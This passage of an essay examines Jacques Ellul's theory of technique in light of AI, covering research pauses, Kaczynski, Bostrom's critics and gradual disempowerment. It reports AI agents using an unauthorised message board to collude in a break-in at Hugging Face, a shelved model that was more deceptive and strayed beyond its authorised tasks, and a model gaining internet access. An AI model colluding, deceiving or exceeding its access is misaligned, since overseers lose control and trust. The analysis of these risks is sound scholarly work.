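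Ellul mentions a case in which scientists paused their own research, though he uses it to show that scientific research is not neutral. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Biologists held off until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with safety barriers matched to each experiment's risk, and not to do the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

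The full pause lasted about seven months. It came from the researchers themselves, who were worried about harm even though their careers could benefit from the work. This counts against Ellul's picture of technicians who accept no limit, but what followed fits his account better. He had written that any disturbance in the system is a "solicitation to have new technologies, new organizations, new procedures established", and biologists got all three and continued their research.

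AI companies went through something similar in 2026, only faster. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. Disconnecting the training runs changed the process itself, so it is a modest case of correction at the source. The halting system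 and the reviews are closer to compensation, because they make it safer to keep building more capable models.

OpenAI also gave up a finished product. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The refusal was real and presumably expensive, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a month later, in November. This fits Ellul's claim that people who abandon a harmful technique replace it with another.

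Only one of the year's halts came from a government. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the government now licenses models in practice, although a presidential order issued the same month disclaims any such requirement. The withdrawal shows that a state has some power over technique, though the government used it for only nineteen days and on two models from one company.

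Ellul, Winner and Dafoe would all expect halts of days or weeks, so longer halts are better evidence for deciding between their views. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) to answer people who thought nobody could restrain a valuable technology. In the 1970s American regulators introduced a rule against vaccines made from strep A bacteria, and revoked it only in the mid-2000s, although the infection was killing about half a million people a year. The rule may well have been a mistake, but it held back a useful technique for about two decades in the country with the largest drug industry. Researchers began a new American trial around 1999, while the rule was still in force.

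Human cloning is another of Grace's examples. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2017, but there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a child, though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. Moral objections are a large part of the reason. By the standard set out above, this is a serious counterexample to Ellul's claim that technicians do not stop for moral reasons. Dafoe can explain it more easily, because a country that cloned people would gain no advantage over its rivals for at least twenty years, and probably none then. Hughes's point also applies, since no industry had come to depend on cloning people.

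Biological weapons are a harder case for Dafoe's argument, because the United States gave them up in the middle of an arms race. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought that the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that they might spread to poorer enemies, so competition explains part of the decision. The Soviet government signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. American officials had good reason to suspect this after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the United States still did not restart its programme.

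## Ellul on computers, and the writers who apply him to AI

Ellul did not expect a computer to escape human control. In *The Technological Society* he classed the "thinking machines" of the early 1950s as second-degree techniques, which serve other techniques. By 1977 he had made computers central to his account of the technological system, but as a means of connecting things. He thought people who feared a rebellious machine misunderstood what computers were for.

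### The computer in the technological system

In *The Technological System*, Ellul starts with what people have to do before and after a computer runs. They choose a goal that they can express in numbers, write a program, collect the data and decide what to do with the results. The machine takes no initiative. Ellul mocks writers who thought otherwise, such as David Rorvik, who described computers as having friendships and mental crises and expected them to succeed humans in evolution.

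Ellul responded more carefully to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a machine could in theory reproduce itself. Von Neumann's automaton builds a new machine from a description and then copies the description into it. Ellul objected that this account keeps relying on a mysterious "one" who supplies the programs and brings the automata together. In his view, the machine does not really reproduce itself, because it reproduces only because somebody programmed it to.

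This objection proves less than Ellul thought, because a person who starts a process may be unable to stop it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. He had written its instructions, but it spread much faster than he intended and he could not stop it.

Ellul also argued that a computer can solve a problem but cannot make a decision. People decide with incomplete information, and hope and fear are part of the situation they have to judge. No calculation could have predicted the panic that spread through France in 1940. But this argument fits badly with automatism, his claim that calculation leaves people nothing to choose. If technique has already turned many decisions into calculations, a computer can take over those decisions. Ellul thought technique was spreading to every field, including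 war.

Ellul thought the real effect of computers was to connect techniques that had grown up separately. Around 1950 there had been no technological system, only "anarchic growth" in separate fields, which institutions could tie together only by rigid rules. Computers let each part receive information from the others and adjust to it. City planners could combine the census with records of building permits, water, power and transport, and an aircraft in flight could stay in contact with many control centres. Ellul compared the whole network of computers to a nervous system. No person or committee had ever done this work, so computers were not taking it from anyone, but people would have no part in it.

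Events have confirmed much of this. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks suspended services, although they had changed nothing themselves. Ellul defined a system as techniques so linked that a change in one alters the others, and the outage is an especially clear example. But people had to repair the damage, with technicians restarting many of the machines by hand.

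Ellul expected people to trust the computer's numbers more than their own experience. He wrote that even when somebody found an error, it would not shake their belief in the whole. From 1999 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing from their branches. Many insisted that the figures were wrong, but it took until 2019 for a High Court judge to find that faults in the software could have caused the shortfalls.

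Ellul was less accurate about what governments would do with the files. Some writers hoped that open data banks would make politics more democratic. Ellul answered that this might have happened if the computer had appeared in a desert, but it had entered a society that was already centralising. He also thought legal protection of privacy was useless, because the state that held the files would decide whether to obey the law. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on every citizen through a single identity number, but the government dropped the plan after a public outcry. A 1978 law set up an independent authority to supervise such files. French agencies have linked many files since, but they have to justify doing so.

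### What Ellul thought computers could not do

Ellul supported his dismissal of a takeover with claims about what computers had achieved. Machine translations were unintelligible, he wrote, and chess-playing machines were "still in the realm of fancy". Computers had proved only theorems that mathematicians already knew, and they could not find the best response to an event their programmers had not foreseen. He took specialists' loss of their early enthusiasm after about 1963 as a sign that the grander hopes were finished.

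Two of these claims were already wrong when he published them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1850s. A chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open, a tournament for human players, early in 1977.

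The others no longer hold either. Machine translation is in everyday use, and programs that learn from examples can deal with situations nobody described to them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude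 far outpaced me near the finish line".

These achievements remove Ellul's main reason for thinking that a machine could not take over, which was that it could not do the work of a mind. They don't show that a machine will take over. Ellul also relied on a remark by another critic of computing, Georges Elgozy, that only a human mind knows it is calculating and knows what the calculation means. That may still be true, but a machine without that knowledge could evade the people trying to stop it.

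More capable computers may strengthen Ellul's claim that computers link different kinds of work, which never depended on their being stupid. He thought a computer could handle only activities already reduced to numbers. Language models can read letters, contracts and medical notes as people wrote them, so firms and governments can now connect work that Ellul thought too vague for a computer. People still choose most of the goals, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but his question about who directs the combined result remains open.

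### Kaczynski and the drift into dependence

The best-known application of Ellul to intelligent machines came from Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician whom the press called the Unabomber. He killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. For *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) studied Kaczynski's letters from prison and copies of the journals, drafts and notes that the FBI had taken from his cabin. Fleming concludes that Kaczynski's critique of technology came mainly from Ellul, whose books on technology, propaganda and revolution Kaczynski had read before writing his manifesto. *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* jointly published the manifesto in September 1995.

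Kaczynski's "industrial-technological system" covers advertising and management as well as machines, much as Ellul's technique does. But according to Fleming, Kaczynski drew on the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, rather than Ellul, for the idea that people need goals that take effort to reach. He concluded that modern life makes people miserable because they did not evolve for it, and that a small group of revolutionaries should destroy the system.

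In *Violence* (1969), Ellul argued that violence only breeds more violence and that Christians can never justify it. Kaczynski's bombings did not make sense under Ellul's theory of technique either, because they targeted scientists and executives, and Ellul thought that individual inventors hardly mattered.

One passage of the manifesto reached computer scientists through Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy came across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found out who had written it only when he turned the page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called the attacks murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

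Kaczynski asks what would happen if machines could do everything better than people. He expects that people would let machines make one decision after another because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for anyone to understand. People would not deliberately hand over power, and machines would not seize it, but by then turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". This is close to Ellul's automatism, but with a machine that can do the choosing. Ellul could not have made this argument in 1977, because he denied that such a machine was possible.

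The passage has lasted because it explains how people could lose control without any rebellion. But it moves too quickly from dependence to helplessness. Hospitals depend on the electricity grid but keep generators, and airlines train pilots to fly by hand. People could keep similar reserves of skill and equipment in case an AI system had to be shut down. However, reserves cost money, and a firm whose competitors do without them will be tempted to do the same.

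Joy himself was more afraid of machines and organisms that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". He took seriously the possibility that Ellul had dismissed in von Neumann's work. He also thought people could still prevent the danger, and proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

### Heystee's case against Bostrom

More recent writers have used Ellul to criticise the field of AI safety. Heystee argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine much more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal. In his best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory.

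Heystee calls something "out-of-control" when it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. By this definition, Heystee argues, technology is already out of control, because people organise society for efficiency and no longer for ends they have chosen. Heystee does not call it "rogue", since that would imply open conflict, and most people cooperate willingly because schools and employers teach them to want what technique can provide.

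Heystee argues that Bostrom and the Center make three mistakes. First, they look for the danger in a particular machine, when it lies in a whole way of organising society that nobody can switch off or reprogram. Second, they assume that people can still redirect the development of AI, although each new technique responds to problems left by earlier ones and calls for a pause do not affect the forces behind AI. Third, by treating the loss of control as a future event, they encourage people to believe that they are in control now.

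Bostrom was writing about a particular kind of machine, so the charge about particular machines is not really an objection to him. A society that cannot steer its technology may still be able to unplug one computer, and whether it can matters a great deal. When discussing whether AI can be redirected, Heystee repeats Ellul's claim that nuclear energy could not develop without the bomb, but the history of the first reactors contradicts this. The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 also show that companies sometimes stop, if only briefly.

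The claim that control is already lost depends on what counts as a human interest. Modern technique serves many purposes that people plainly have, such as keeping their children alive. If schools and employers have shaped people's other wishes, those people may be less free than they think, but technique still gives them what they want. Heystee needs an account of what is good for people that does not rest only on their wishes, but does not offer one.

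The same article contains a better objection to Bostrom. He wants programmers to give AI human values, which assumes that people chose those values freely. Suppose hospital managers have learned to judge their work by the number of patients treated per bed. An AI that followed their values perfectly would pursue that number more effectively than they could. Nobody would have lost control of the machine, so better control of AI systems would not answer the objection.

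Heystee concedes that a rogue AI could threaten human existence and defers to technical experts on how likely that is. He wants to keep that danger from hiding the present one. When he wrote in 2023, he could also say that no particular machine had yet defied people in a significant way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to that investigation, OpenAI agents in supposedly separate test environments used an unauthorised message board in July 2026 to coordinate the break-in at Hugging Face. Readers of Ellul can therefore no longer treat disobedient machines as a distraction from the real problem.

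### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Their argument resembles Ellul's but does not build on it, since it starts from the incentives of firms and governments rather than a theory of technique.

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to care what people want. Citizens could still vote and complain, but they could no longer strike or withhold much tax. Changes in one area would also affect the others. For example, companies that earned most of a country's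 income with AI could use the money to influence its laws in favour of more automation.

Oil states offer some evidence for this. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and many such governments give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969. If the comparison holds, countries with strong institutions may keep them for some time after AI has replaced most workers. But oil did not replace Norway's workers or soldiers, so its institutions faced a much easier test than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

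Kulveit and colleagues think people are protected now in large part because their work is needed. Ellul disagreed that being needed protects people, since he thought they had already lost control of the direction of technique while still doing nearly all the work. His view therefore gives little reason to fear automation more than other techniques, whereas Kulveit and colleagues see the replacement of human labour as the main danger. The history of strikes lends their view some support, because workers in many countries won shorter hours and the vote partly because employers and governments could not do without them. A workforce that nobody needs could not win concessions this way.

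### Readers of Ellul in 2025 and 2026

Ellul's recent readers disagree about what AI adds to his theory. The political scientist Patrick Chastenet, who published a book of conversations with Ellul, argues that AI fits Ellul's definition of technique and that people should stop treating it as sacred. This follows Ellul's argument in *The New Demons* (1973) that technique enslaves people because they have transferred their sense of the sacred to it. On this view, AI is a method like any other, and people could judge it by its results if they stopped expecting salvation from it.

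Gabriel Azaïs goes further and calls autonomous AI a myth that hides the technological system. Ellul had said much the same about computers in 1977, when he called ideas of the robot as servant or rebel "a bunch of fancies". Talk of a machine with a will of its own can draw attention away from the companies that build it and the offices that install it. But even if people exaggerate how independent AI agents are, the agents can act on their own in ways their operators did not intend, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face.

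In *Against the Machine* (2025), the English writer Paul Kingsnorth draws on Ellul and other critics of industrial society to describe a single force that uproots people from places, traditions and religion. He takes seriously the idea that something spiritual may be coming into the world through AI, and he urges readers to set firm limits on the technology they use. Ellul would have recognised the call for limits. But he wrote that the technological system has no intention or objective, and Kingsnorth's suggestion implies that it has something like both.

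Other writers accept that technology follows a fixed course and welcome it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, do not draw on Ellul, but some of their evidence resembles his. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies people develop and roughly in what order. In their view, AI that replaces workers entirely is therefore bound to come, because it will be more productive than AI that only helps them.

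Barnett and colleagues cite as evidence that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They quote Robert Merton, who wrote the foreword to Ellul's book in 1964, on how common such discoveries are. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both developed irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracy, although they had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

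These examples show that particular inventors are replaceable, as Ellul also believed, but not that the course of technology is fixed. Hall and Héroult lived in industrial societies that wanted cheap aluminium and would pay for it. The Aztecs built one of the world's largest cities without iron tools or wheeled carts, so technologies need not arrive in the same order everywhere. Barnett and colleagues allow for local conditions, but the more differences such conditions explain, the less the theory predicts. Their view is also more deterministic than Ellul's, since he left open the possibility that enough people would change course.

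Barnett and colleagues differ from Ellul most about whether the result is good. They expect full automation to bring abundance, longer lives and the power to "sculpt our emotional states with precision". Kaczynski had feared something similar, that engineers would alter people until they were content in a world that did not need them. Ellul classed methods of adapting people to their circumstances as human techniques, and he would have seen this one as a way to make the system comfortable enough that nobody objected.

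Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects the claim that nobody can steer technology. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, he argues for differential technological development, or speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, which supports part of his case. Even if AI that can replace every worker is inevitable, a ten-year delay could give researchers time to learn how to stop such systems when they misbehave, and governments time to decide how people without jobs will live.
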